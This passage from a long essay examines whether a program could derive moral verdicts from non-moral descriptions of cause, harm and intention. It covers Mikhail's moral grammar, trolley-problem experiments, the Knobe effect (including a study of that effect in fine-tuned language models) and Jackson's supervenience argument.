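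Two rules then produce the verdict: a prohibition on intentional battery and the principle of double effect. According to *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007), people have tacit knowledge of both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention needs the agent's utilities as an input, and the fourth step supplies them. In the calculation for Switch, every death had a utility of −1. Suppose instead that Hank hates the lone man and is indifferent to the five, so that the man's death is worth +1 to him and the other deaths 0. The same equations then imply that he intends to kill, because he would have had no reason to pull the lever if the man were going to die anyway. Under the presumption of good intentions, we use the first set of utilities rather than the second.

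### The act tree

Mikhail draws the finished description as an *act tree*. The idea goes back to *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998), which took it mainly from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Suppose a woman moves her finger, thereby flips a switch, and thereby turns on a light. Some philosophers see one act with three descriptions, but Goldman counts three acts, each of which *generates* the next. The generation can be causal, as with the light, or it can depend on a convention, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window.

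Treating these as separate acts gives each one its own place in a diagram. The trunk of the tree runs from the agent's first movement up to the goal, so the acts between them are means. Side effects go on branches. The trees in Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, a set of lecture slides, come to this:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | throwing the switch → turning the train → preventing it from killing the men | touching the man → throwing him → causing the train to hit him → preventing it from killing the men |
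| Batteries | one, on a branch: causing the train to hit the man | three, on the trunk: the touch, the throw and the collision |
| Homicide | on the branch, after the collision | on a branch that leaves the trunk at the collision |

The homicide is a side effect in both trees. Mikhail's account therefore needs to show only that someone who pushes the large man commits battery as a means. This avoids the problem of closeness, which arises when an account has to show that the person intends the man's death. Quinn's idea of direct agency avoids the problem in a similar way.

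The trees also separate Footbridge from Loop, which the causal equations could not do. In Loop, nobody touches or throws the man on the side track, so the collision is the only battery in the trunk. But a rule that forbids any battery as a means would still forbid both cases. To permit Loop and forbid Footbridge, the rule would have to depend on the number of batteries or how the agent commits them.

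### Evidence from trolley cases

In Mikhail and colleagues' first three experiments, 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether various actions were permissible. Their verdicts were widely shared, did not depend on gender, and matched the predictions of the act trees. Their explanations varied widely and consistently failed to state the principles behind the verdicts. One participant found it "amazing that I would not throw a person but would throw a switch". Among 40 people, the difference in verdicts between Switch and Footbridge gave a chi-squared value of 29.0. The value would have been 40 if everyone had permitted throwing the switch and nobody had permitted throwing the man.

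A much larger web study by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others followed in 2007. It included Loop and a variant called Man-in-Front, in which a heavy object stands behind the man on the looping track. The object would stop the trolley by itself, so the man's death is a side effect. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014) gives the percentages of participants who found the sacrifice permissible. These figures appear below beside the averages from Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' 42-country survey.

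| Case | Is the harm to the one person a means? | Web study, 2007 | 42 countries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | no | 85% | 81% |
| Man-in-Front | no | 72% | not included |
| Loop | yes | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | yes | 12% | 51% |

Switch, Loop and Footbridge come in the same order in both surveys, but the gaps between them differ. The surveys recruited people differently, and participants in the first judged what was permissible while those in the second judged what the bystander should do, so the percentages are not directly comparable. May also mentions evidence that East Asian respondents are slightly less willing than Western ones to sacrifice the one. The difference between Switch and Footbridge also appears in children as young as three, and in stories about lost money or emotional distress instead of death.

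Loop and Man-in-Front are the better test of double effect, because the bystander makes the same movement in both, but the evidence from them is weaker. The difference between them was 16 points in the web study and 14 in an earlier study of Mikhail's (62% against 48%), while Switch and Footbridge were 73 points apart. If the distinction between means and side effects explained both differences, they should be similar in size. Joshua Greene and colleagues found no significant difference between Loop and Man-in-Front using versions modelled closely on Mikhail's. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich suggest that the original wording partly caused the difference Mikhail found, because it called the victim a "heavy object" in Loop but not in Man-in-Front. Experiments with different stories do find that people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, but May notes that the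 effect is often small.

### Testing the tree itself

Verdicts are indirect evidence about act trees, since many descriptions could lead to the same verdict. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, tried to test the trees more directly with linguistic probes. Such a probe could use the word "by". If someone accepts "he saved the five by making the trolley hit the man" for Footbridge but rejects it for Switch, the collision is probably on the trunk of their tree for Footbridge and on a branch of their tree for Switch.

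The first of their six studies tested the trees for two classic dilemmas, and the data supported them. It also produced some findings that the trees had not predicted, and the next three studies explored possible explanations. The fifth applied the method to a less familiar case to show how it could settle disputes about how people represent an action. In the sixth, Levine and colleagues compared their method with an alternative and argued that theirs captured people's representations better. The unexpected findings in the first study support the method because they show that the probes can produce results the theory did not predict.

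### The presumption of good intentions

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) examined the fourth conversion in a separate set of experiments, reported in *Presumed Innocent?*. They point out that general theories of how people infer goals do not explain it. According to one influential theory, even infants assume that agents take the most efficient route to their goals. But pulling the lever is an equally efficient way to save the five and to kill the one, so efficiency alone cannot show which is the goal. Levine and colleagues think people also rely on prior knowledge about what people usually want. They compare this with an experiment in which someone pulls a cloth with a toy on it. Ten-month-old infants can take either the cloth or the toy to be the goal, but they favour the toy if they have already seen the person reach for it.

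In the first experiment on the presumption, 169 adults read a story in which Hank throws a switch, saving five men and killing one. The researchers told one group that he wanted to save the five and another that he wanted to kill the one. They told a third group nothing about his purpose. Everyone then said whether throwing the switch was permissible and chose between two explanations of why he did it.

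| What the group learned | Number of people | "To save the five" | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about his purpose | 60 | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| He wanted to save the five | 54 | 98.1% | 77.8% |
| He wanted to kill the one | 55 | 32.7% | 49.1% |

Telling people that Hank meant well made almost no difference, which suggests that they had already assumed it. Most people dropped this assumption when the story contradicted it.

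Another possible explanation is that people infer Hank's goal from the number of deaths. A man who wanted as many deaths as possible would have left the switch alone, so throwing it is evidence that Hank prefers fewer deaths. Levine and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment in which throwing the switch saves one man and kills five. If people were making this inference, they should now think that Hank meant to kill the five. Levine and colleagues conclude that adults and preschool children both use the presumption. In an earlier version of the work, Levine's master's thesis, the children were three to five years old.

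The answer options limit what the first experiment can establish. Participants could not answer that Hank wanted both effects, or that he wanted to save the five and was glad to kill the one. This matters because *Means to an end* (2025) starts from a rival hypothesis, that people tend to assume consequences are intentional. Of the 60 participants, 59 chose "to save the five", which shows that they did not take the killing to be Hank's *main* purpose, but some of them may still have thought that he intended it.

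The figures on permissibility also count against double effect as an account of ordinary judgement. In the group that learned of Hank's wish to kill, 27 people called the act permissible, but only 18 chose "to save the five" as his reason. So at least nine people accepted that he meant to kill and still thought he was allowed to throw the switch. Perhaps they were judging what anyone in Hank's position may do, not his reasons for doing it.

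### Personal force and emotion

*Are Trolley Dilemma Judgment Mechanisms Evolutionary Adaptations?* (Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili, 2018) lists the combination of personal force and physical closeness, as in Footbridge, as a factor separate from the distinction between means and side effects. Pushing the man with a pole involves personal force, while dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch does not, although his body stops the trolley in both cases. A defender of moral grammar can reply that the tree for Footbridge already includes the touch and the throw. But the prohibition on battery as a means would also forbid using the trapdoor, so moral grammar needs another rule to explain any difference in how people judge the two cases.

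Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone produces a negative emotion, which leads people to reject the act. In 2001, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion for cases like Footbridge than for cases like Switch. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe the reply from supporters of moral grammar that people must work out who did what to whom, and with what intention, before they can respond emotionally. This seems right, and it means that even a theory based on emotion needs some kind of conversion. But the conversion need not use concepts like battery. A simpler description, such as "he shoves someone and the person gets hurt", might be enough to cause the emotion.

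### Is the grammar universal and innate?

Mikhail also argues, more ambitiously, that parts of the moral grammar are innate. He claims, as Noam Chomsky did about language, that children acquire a moral sense too quickly and easily to have learned it from what they see and hear. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) reach a similar conclusion from web surveys and data on patients with brain damage. They hold that at least some moral judgements are universal and depend on principles that people cannot access, which suggests that nobody explicitly taught them.

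In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin (2012) objects that people disagree too much for everyone to have the same rule. In the web study, 44% of respondents found pulling the lever in Loop impermissible and 56% found it permissible. If everyone has the same rule, one of these groups has presumably misapplied it, and it is hard to dismiss nearly half of the respondents as mistaken. Martin also cites evidence that men and women judge some dilemmas differently, contrary to the early experiments, and that people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. The two act trees do not represent age or kinship.

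Mikhail could add such facts to the trees, and he could attribute some disagreement to distraction or misreading, as linguists do when speakers make slips. But Demont warns that if psychologists count only the judgements they believe reflect the underlying grammar, their theory will fit the data trivially.

Even complete agreement would not prove that a rule is innate, because people everywhere might learn it from similar experiences. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili considers social learning as an alternative explanation, and examines whether Catholics might have acquired the principle of double effect from their religious upbringing. A program could use the conversions whether people are born with them or learn them.

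Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mental states* that people look for information about intentions only when the expected benefits outweigh the effort and social risk. People also give more weight to signs that an act was unintentional if a relative did it than if a stranger did. May notes that intention matters less in judgements about purity than in judgements about harm, since people tend to condemn even accidental incest. A procedure that always infers a goal before reaching a verdict would then describe only some moral judgements. It might still be a good design for a program, since people's reasons for ignoring an intention need not apply to it.

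### Where the moral content enters

The first two conversions produce a description of events and causes. The third marks effects as good or bad, and the fourth uses those marks to infer what Hank intended, so a moral judgement comes before the inference about intention. The Knobe effect, in which moral judgement influences what people call intentional, suggests an even closer connection between the two. One could make the third conversion descriptive by marking death as something people usually try to avoid. The presumption about Hank's goal would then be based on how often people try to avoid death, and no one would have to judge that death is bad.

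The fifth step is harder to rewrite. Demont argues that Mikhail never explains how an "ought" gets into the description. Marking a death as bad does not imply that anyone should refrain from anything, so the prohibition has to come from legal concepts such as battery, which Mikhail takes from official legal definitions. Demont doubts that such a concept could be innate, because it is hard to imagine how anyone would verify that a child tacitly grasps it.

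Researchers could answer part of this objection by varying contact and consent in simple stories and seeing whether a child's judgements change, even if the child has never heard the word "battery". Also, as descriptive ethics, the theory only has to report that people treat unconsented contact as forbidden. Demont's point is stronger against anyone who hopes to get justified principles from the grammar, and Mikhail hopes that the principles he describes can also be justified.

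The definition of battery causes a more practical problem. In Demont's account, it covers touching someone without "express, implied or hypothetical consent". The usher who pushes a spectator aside to save a falling child touches him without asking, as a means of saving the child. If the push is not battery, that is presumably because the spectator would have agreed to it. But Parfit thought the large man in Footbridge could rationally agree to die for the five. If hypothetical consent means what a person could rationally agree to, pushing the large man may not be battery either, and the tree for Footbridge loses the feature that was supposed to explain the verdict. If it means what this particular man would have said, it is a psychological fact missing from the story.

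### Giving the steps to a program

Each conversion adds information that the story leaves out. A program needs a list of effects that people seek or avoid, a default rule about goals, a standard for consent, and enough general knowledge to infer that the collision killed the man. A language model could supply all of this from a plain story, without a modeller writing equations. But the modeller would not see which assumptions had been made unless the language model also had to produce the act tree.

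The experiments on people suggest ways to check such a tree. A tester could give the program three versions of Hank's story that differ only in what they reveal about his purpose. A program that never revised its presumption of good intentions would do well on the first two and fail the third. Reversing the numbers, so that the switch saves one man and kills five, would help detect a program that is repeating a familiar analysis of the trolley problem. The tester could also ask about individual links, as Levine, Leslie and Mikhail did with their probes, because a program can reach the usual verdict on Footbridge from the wrong tree. A program that forbids the push only because the agent touches someone will also forbid the usher from reaching the child.

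## Whether cause and intention are free of moral judgement

A program that derives wrongness from causes and intentions explains something only if it can identify those causes and intentions without first judging what is wrong. Most philosophers have assumed that people also decide whether someone acted intentionally before deciding whether the act was wrong, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*. Experiments since 2003 suggest that moral judgement in turn affects how people use words such as "intentionally", "caused" and "allowed", even when the story they are given states what the agent wanted.

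### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of the people who read it said that he helped the environment intentionally.

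In both versions the chairman foresees the effect, but it serves none of his goals, so it is a side effect. A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced him with a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and does not care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he took them out intentionally.

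This difference, the Knobe effect, has mostly held up. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two successful replications, one with a somewhat larger effect than the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% said he acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. In an exploratory analysis, this gap was about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points wider among managers than among other people.

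Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students, who each read one of sixteen new scenarios, with 26 students per scenario. Groups of that size would normally be enough to detect a difference as large as Knobe's, so the new scenarios or the population may explain the result. The effect may be less general than the results for the chairman scenario suggest.

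It is not confined to the word "intentionally", however. Knobe (2010), in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, reports how far people agreed with other sentences about the chairman, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the midpoint:

| Sentence | Help version | Harm version |
|---|---|---|
| He decided to help/harm the environment | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| He helped/harmed the environment in order to increase profits | 3.0 | 4.6 |
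| He increased profits by helping/harming the environment | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The last two rows are a problem for the act trees in Mikhail's theory, which are supposed to explain people's moral judgements. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail tested those trees with the word "by". If people accept "by" more readily when an effect is bad, their moral judgement may already have shaped the tree.

People respond differently to the verb "intend" than to the adverb "intentionally". They were more inclined to say that the chairman intended to harm the environment than that he intended to help it, but on average they did not agree with either sentence. Formal definitions of intention may therefore be closer to the ordinary meaning of the verb than to that of the adverb.

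### Pens and ventilators

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, found a similar effect on judgements about causes. In their example, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The problem would not have arisen if either of them had left their pen, so both acts are but-for causes.

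Halpern and Hitchcock report that Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and got a smaller difference, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, his rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing in both stories, so people seem to judge how much of a cause she is partly by comparing her with the professor.

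The effect does not seem to depend on the professor's act being unusual, because it persisted when a later version said that professors always take pens and assistants never do. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe found that norms about how a machine should function, which are not moral, have the same kind of influence.

Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong studied the distinction between doing and allowing with a story about a doctor who disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator. In one version, the doctor thinks the man deserves to die with dignity. In the other, he thinks a "bum" should not take up his time and resources. In both, he makes the same movement and hopes the man will die. Participants rated whether the doctor ended the man's life or allowed it to end, on a seven-point scale where higher scores favoured "ended". The average was 3.0 for the first version and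 4.6 for the second. Even among people who read the first version, those who thought euthanasia wrong were less inclined to say "allowed".

The patient's wishes can also affect how people describe a doctor's role in a death. In a study summarised on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2022), people tended to say that doctors who followed a patient's wishes allowed the patient's life to end, and that doctors who ignored them ended it. This held for both lethal injections and withholding treatment. A lethal injection would not count as allowing death under any of the analyses of doing and allowing discussed earlier.

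There is also evidence that judgements about cause and intention shape moral judgement, as philosophers expected. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between actions and omissions affects moral judgement mainly through judgements about causes, and that the distinction between means and side effects affects it through judgements about intention. Both distinctions also changed how people described cases that had nothing to do with morality. So non-moral thinking about causes and intentions does influence moral judgement, but the question remains how much moral judgement already influences how people think about causes and intentions.

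### Three explanations

One explanation is that people's judgements are biased. They want to blame the chairman, so they look for something that would justify it and call the harm intentional. Another is that people say he harmed the environment intentionally in order to convey that he is to blame, because saying that he didn't do so intentionally might sound like an excuse. On both explanations, the concept of intentional action could be purely descriptive. Knobe defends a third explanation, that what is good or bad helps determine whether the concept applies.

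If the effect came from an emotional urge to blame, people with weak emotional responses should not show it. Liane Young and colleagues tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that such responses depend on. All of them said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and like other people they said he helped it unintentionally. In an unpublished experiment by Keys and Pizarro, describing the agent as nice or nasty changed how much people blamed him but had no significant effect on whether they thought he acted intentionally. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle found that people generally judge intention faster than blame.

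The best evidence against this kind of bias comes from stories in which breaking a rule turns out well. Suppose that the receptionist was planning to stab someone with a pen but could not, because the pens were gone. This result is good, so nobody is to blame for it. Hitchcock and Knobe found that people still pick out the rule-breaker as the cause in such stories, which a wish to blame someone for a bad outcome cannot explain.

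To test whether people are answering a question about blame rather than intention, Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski let participants choose between two statements: that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and is responsible, or that he did not harm it intentionally but is responsible. Participants could blame him by choosing either statement, but they were as inclined as before to say that he acted intentionally. Tiziana Zalla and colleagues found the usual pattern among people with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to take questions literally. It is also hard to see how denying that he harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits could sound like an excuse.

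Knobe is a party to this dispute, and evidence against one source of bias does not rule out all others. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments by Mark Alicke in which people were more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they had a low opinion of that person, which is what we would expect if their judgements were biased. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues consider the debate far from settled. They report that other researchers suggest people form further beliefs about the chairman's attitudes, which could explain their answers without assuming that the concept of intention is normative.

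Knobe's own model can be illustrated with a scale of attitudes from −5, strongly against an outcome, to 5, strongly in favour. People expect a slightly positive attitude to helping the environment, say 1, and a slightly negative one to harming it, say −1. They count an agent as "in favour" if his attitude is at least, say, 1 point above the expected one. The chairman is indifferent, so his attitude is 0, which is well below the threshold of 2 for helping but just meets the threshold of 0 for harming. The model also fits the finding that people tend to call a harm unintentional if the agent deeply regrets it, since regret would put him below the threshold.

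In this model, the agent's attitude is a fact about him, and moral judgement sets the point it is compared with. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (Phillips, Luguri and Knobe) extends the idea to the other effects of moral judgement, explaining them by which alternative possibilities people consider relevant. In one experiment, people read a morally neutral story and described what an agent in it could have done differently. *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* (Sytsma, 2023) reports that this changed their causal judgements in much the same way as making the agent's act immoral did, and re-examines whether the result supports Phillips, Luguri and Knobe's explanation.

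Even if Knobe is right, a moral theory based on intention need not be circular. In his model, people first judge that harming the environment is bad, then that the chairman harmed it intentionally, and only then that he deserves blame. The judgement about intention therefore depends on whether the harm is bad, not on whether he deserves blame. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about causes. A rule against taking pens can help to determine who caused the problem, because anyone can tell who broke the rule without knowing what happened next. A rule against causing problems could not help, because we would already need to know who caused the problem to tell who broke the rule.

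### Suffering as evidence of intent

*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* includes the Knobe effect in a causal model. The agent's intention *A*, the victim's vulnerability *P* and the harmful action *H* are at first independent. Suffering *S* depends on *P* and *H*, and perceived wrongness depends on *A* and *S*. The model then adds an arrow from *S* back to *A*, because people who see suffering infer that someone intended it, and they infer more intention when the outcome is bad. Another link lowers a being's perceived vulnerability as its perceived agency rises, so that people find it hard to sympathise with a villain. With these additions the model is no longer causal in the usual sense, since suffering does not cause the intention that preceded it.

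The paper writes the inference from suffering as an application of Bayes' rule:

Pr(*A* | *S*, *H*) ∝ Pr(*S* | *A*, *H*) × Pr(*A*)

Such an inference can be reasonable and free of moral judgement. Suppose that one in ten people who step on a stranger's foot mean to hurt him, and that the stranger is in pain afterwards 80% of the time if they mean it and 20% of the time if they do not. If the stranger is in pain, the probability that the person meant to hurt him rises from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Pain is evidence of intent here because it is more common when the person means to cause it.

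The chairman's case is different because we know from the story what he foresaw and cared about. If the harm is evidence about his intentions, the help should be too, unless the probabilities already depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. The model makes the inference depend directly on whether the outcome is good or bad, so it describes the Knobe effect without explaining it. The paper aims to put an existing psychological theory into equations and does not defend or test it.

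### The effect in language models

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the Knobe effect in language models. They compared pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each model rated how intentional a side effect was, from 0 to 10, in 40 harmful and 40 beneficial scenarios, 283 times each. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones:

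| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier experiment, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their ratings of harmful and beneficial side effects differed by 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues treat this only as a rough point of reference. Even when a model's gap is similar, its ratings can differ from people's. People rated beneficial side effects 4.47 on average, but the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rated them 6.55, which means it rated even these as fairly intentional.

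Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the effect, but the pretrained models may have been bad at the task. The pretrained averages all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, and a model that does not treat the prompt as a request for a rating could produce middling numbers like these for every scenario.

The same doubt applies to their method of removing the effect. They ran a scenario through the pretrained model up to a chosen layer, then through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model. With the best layer, the gap fell to 0.03 or less in the three models they tested. Performance on four standard benchmarks fell by about 1% on average, but the pretrained models also do well on those benchmarks, so this does not show that the combined model could still do the rating task.

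The paper calls the effect a "moral bias", which takes a side in the dispute about people. If the ordinary concept of intentional action is normative, a fine-tuned model that rates harmful side effects as more intentional may be using the word correctly. A designer who wants a narrower, non-normative concept would do better to ask the model whether the agent foresaw the effect and whether the effect served a goal.

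### Three points of comparison

The formal definitions discussed earlier also combine facts with a point of comparison that someone has to supply. For causes it is the normality ordering of possible worlds, for harm the default, and for intention the reference set of alternative actions. Each could in principle come from non-moral facts:

| Parameter | A non-moral setting | Where it works | Where it fails |
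|---|---|---|---|
| Normality ordering | how often people act that way | the hiker who forgets his weekly watering; the match and the oxygen | the pens; the neighbour who usually forgets |
| Default for harm | the person's condition beforehand | the golf clubs Alice keeps; the clubs she steals | the clerk who keeps clubs Bob has paid for |
| Reference set for intention | each option the agent considered, one at a time | the two jobs; the schools and clinics; the new shoes | cases where nobody knows what the agent considered |

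In the story about the pens, professors and assistants both usually take them. If frequency determines what is normal, a world where either of them leaves the pens alone is less normal than the actual one, so neither act counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention another non-moral standard, which treats the initial state as normal and any change as a departure from it. Both acts are then equally good causes. Most participants singled out the professor, but neither standard gives that result.

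The department's rule does single him out, and a program could record the rule as a social fact. But suppose the rule allowed only men to take pens, and a man and a woman each took one. The rule would make the woman's act the better candidate for the cause of the problem, but people who thought the rule unjust would probably disagree. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found that opponents of abortion are more inclined than supporters of abortion rights to see an abortion as a cause of what happens afterwards. This suggests that people rely on the norms they accept themselves, so a program that records the official rule will match their judgements only when they endorse that rule.

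Choosing the default against which harm is measured raises much the same problem. Using Bob's earlier condition as the default gives the wrong result for the clerk. Using what clerks usually do works better in an honest shop, where they nearly always hand over what customers have bought. But in a shop whose clerks keep the goods nine times out of ten, keeping them would become the default and the harm would be 0. Making delivery the default after any payment would avoid this, but that rule depends on what the clerk owes Bob.

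For intention, the reference set is easier to choose without moral judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used society's idea of the moral choice to show that the man who rescues George also intends to protect his shoes. A program could get the same result by comparing his action with each of his other options separately and collecting the resulting intentions. This method also gives plausible results in the examples of the two jobs and of the schools and clinics.

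The list of options still needs a limit. Suppose a woman takes a bus to a museum when she could have arrived sooner by driving through a crowd. The visit is worth 10 to her, the bus ride −2, the drive −1 and injuring the crowd −100. Taking the bus is therefore worth 8 and driving −91. If the crowd were certain to be safe, driving would be worth 9, more than the bus, so she counts as taking the bus to protect the crowd. Few people would say that, because she never considered driving through it. Counting only the options an agent considered avoids this result. What someone considered is a psychological fact, though often hard to discover.

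This setting does not reproduce the Knobe effect. Suppose the chairman values the profits at 1 and the environment at 0. If the profits were secure anyway, rejecting the programme would also be worth 1, so he intends the profits. If only the effect on the environment were certain, rejecting the programme would be worth 0, so he does not intend that effect. These values are the same whether the programme helps or harms the environment. A different reference set would not change this, since he has only two options.

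### Using technical concepts

A modeller can accept such departures from ordinary language. Physicists define "work" so that someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does none, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. But a law promising people pay for their work would be misapplied if "work" were read in the physicists' sense, and a moral rule can go wrong in the same way if a program replaces its ordinary terms with technical ones.

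The technical concept of intention suits the doctrine of double effect better than the ordinary one. If an agent intends whatever people say he brings about intentionally, the chairman intends the harm to the environment. By the same standard, Strategic Bomber might well intend the deaths of the children near the munitions plant, and few grave harms would still count as side effects that the doctrine could permit. The formal definition keeps side effects separate from means and ends. A program that uses it should describe the chairman's harm as "foreseen but not aimed at", because many users would take "not intentional" as an excuse.

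Blame also doesn't have to depend on whether people call an act "intentional". In the German survey, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that people who thought the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame, on a scale from 1 to 6. Cushman's *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (2015) divides the ordinary idea of intentional action into beliefs, desires, plans, actions and outcomes, and argues that different moral judgements depend on different parts. Judgements of character depend mostly on desires, so people think badly of a man who has wished for years that his neighbour would die, even if he has done nothing. Judgements of wrongness depend on actions and the mental states behind them, while punishment also depends on the outcome.

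A program could store these parts separately and use only the relevant ones in each rule. Most are descriptive, but negligence is an exception. On Cushman's account, negligent people carry out a plan they should have rejected, and would have rejected if they had thought harder about its consequences. To identify negligence, the program would need a standard for how carefully people should think.

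For causes, the technical option is to count every but-for cause and let a later rule select among them. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right, philosophically speaking, to call one of them alone the cause. The program would list both the professor and the assistant, and a rule about responsibility would pick out the professor because he broke a legitimate rule. The rule about responsibility still contains a moral judgement, but a reader can see it and dispute it. Hitchcock and Knobe think that ordinary causal judgements are selective because they identify what someone should change to prevent the problem from happening again. A program that listed every cause would have to work this out separately if it needed this information.

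The distinction between doing and allowing harm is the hardest case, because the evidence that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it consists largely of people's reactions to examples. If people say that a doctor "allowed" a death partly because they approve of what she did, their approval helps produce their agreement with the doctrine, so that agreement is weak evidence for it. A defender can avoid this problem by classifying the cases with a technical test, such as Bennett's count of possible movements, and then asking people only what is permissible. Cushman and Young's results suggest that people would still judge actions and omissions somewhat differently. But this would support a doctrine about the technical distinction, which puts a doctor who switches off a ventilator in the same category as an intruder who does so.

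## What a complete descriptive representation would have to contain

Even if a modeller defines cause, harm and intention without moral terms, a program can still go wrong if the description of a case leaves out a promise, a threat or a receipt. An ideal description would be purely factual and omit nothing morally relevant, so whenever two cases differed morally, a program could work out the difference from their descriptions.

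Such a program would have to classify what happened, for instance as breaking a promise or taking something without the owner's consent, and judge whether it was wrong. The classification does not settle the judgement, since someone may break a promise to save a life. The facts might therefore be enough to classify an act but not to judge it.

### Supervenience and Jackson's argument

The main reason to think an ideal description exists is supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement matched the first in amount, method, the customers' trust and every consequence, it seems that the second could not be right either.

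*Weak* supervenience means that no two acts within a single possible world can differ only morally. The connection between facts and rightness could still vary between worlds, so that right acts maximise happiness in one world and satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in another. *Strong* supervenience means that the connection is the same in every possible world. A program that judges invented cases needs the strong version, because a trolley story describes a merely possible world.

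It is also hard to say which facts morality supervenes on. If it supervenes on the natural facts, a possible world with supernatural beings might be a counterexample. If it supervenes on all the non-moral facts, a hedonist who identifies goodness with pleasantness can object that two worlds might differ only in how much pleasantness they contain. If it supervenes on all the facts, including moral ones, the supervenience thesis is trivial. The philosopher Frank Jackson instead uses the properties that descriptive words pick out, which assumes that the language has enough descriptive words.

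In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson argues from supervenience that every moral term has a descriptive match. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out a simplified version for the word "right":

1. Take every possible right act and describe it completely, listing every natural property it has or lacks, including its relations to everything else in its world.
2. Call these descriptions D1, D2 and so on, and join them into one long description, "D1 or D2 or …".
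3. Every right act fits the long description, because it fits one of the parts.
4. No other act fits it. If one did, it would have exactly the same natural properties as some right act without being right, which supervenience rules out.
5. "Right" and "D1 or D2 or …" therefore apply to exactly the same possible acts.

Jackson adds that properties which necessarily go together are the same property, and concludes that rightness is a descriptive property. Non-naturalists, who think moral properties are their own kind of property, reject this premise. They point out that being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle necessarily go together but seem to be different properties. A program could use the descriptive property that necessarily goes with rightness whichever side is correct.

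Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects to an earlier part of the argument. He argues that the match follows only from theses that are stronger and more doubtful than Jackson's own supervenience thesis, which compares whole worlds.

Even if the match exists, a programmer may not be able to use it. The first step is to list all the right acts, which requires already knowing which acts are right. The list may also be infinite. In notes on Jackson's book, the philosopher Robert Brandom points out that Jackson allows for a language with infinitely long sentences and does not assume that any procedure could generate the parts of the description one after another. If no procedure could do this, no program could contain the match.

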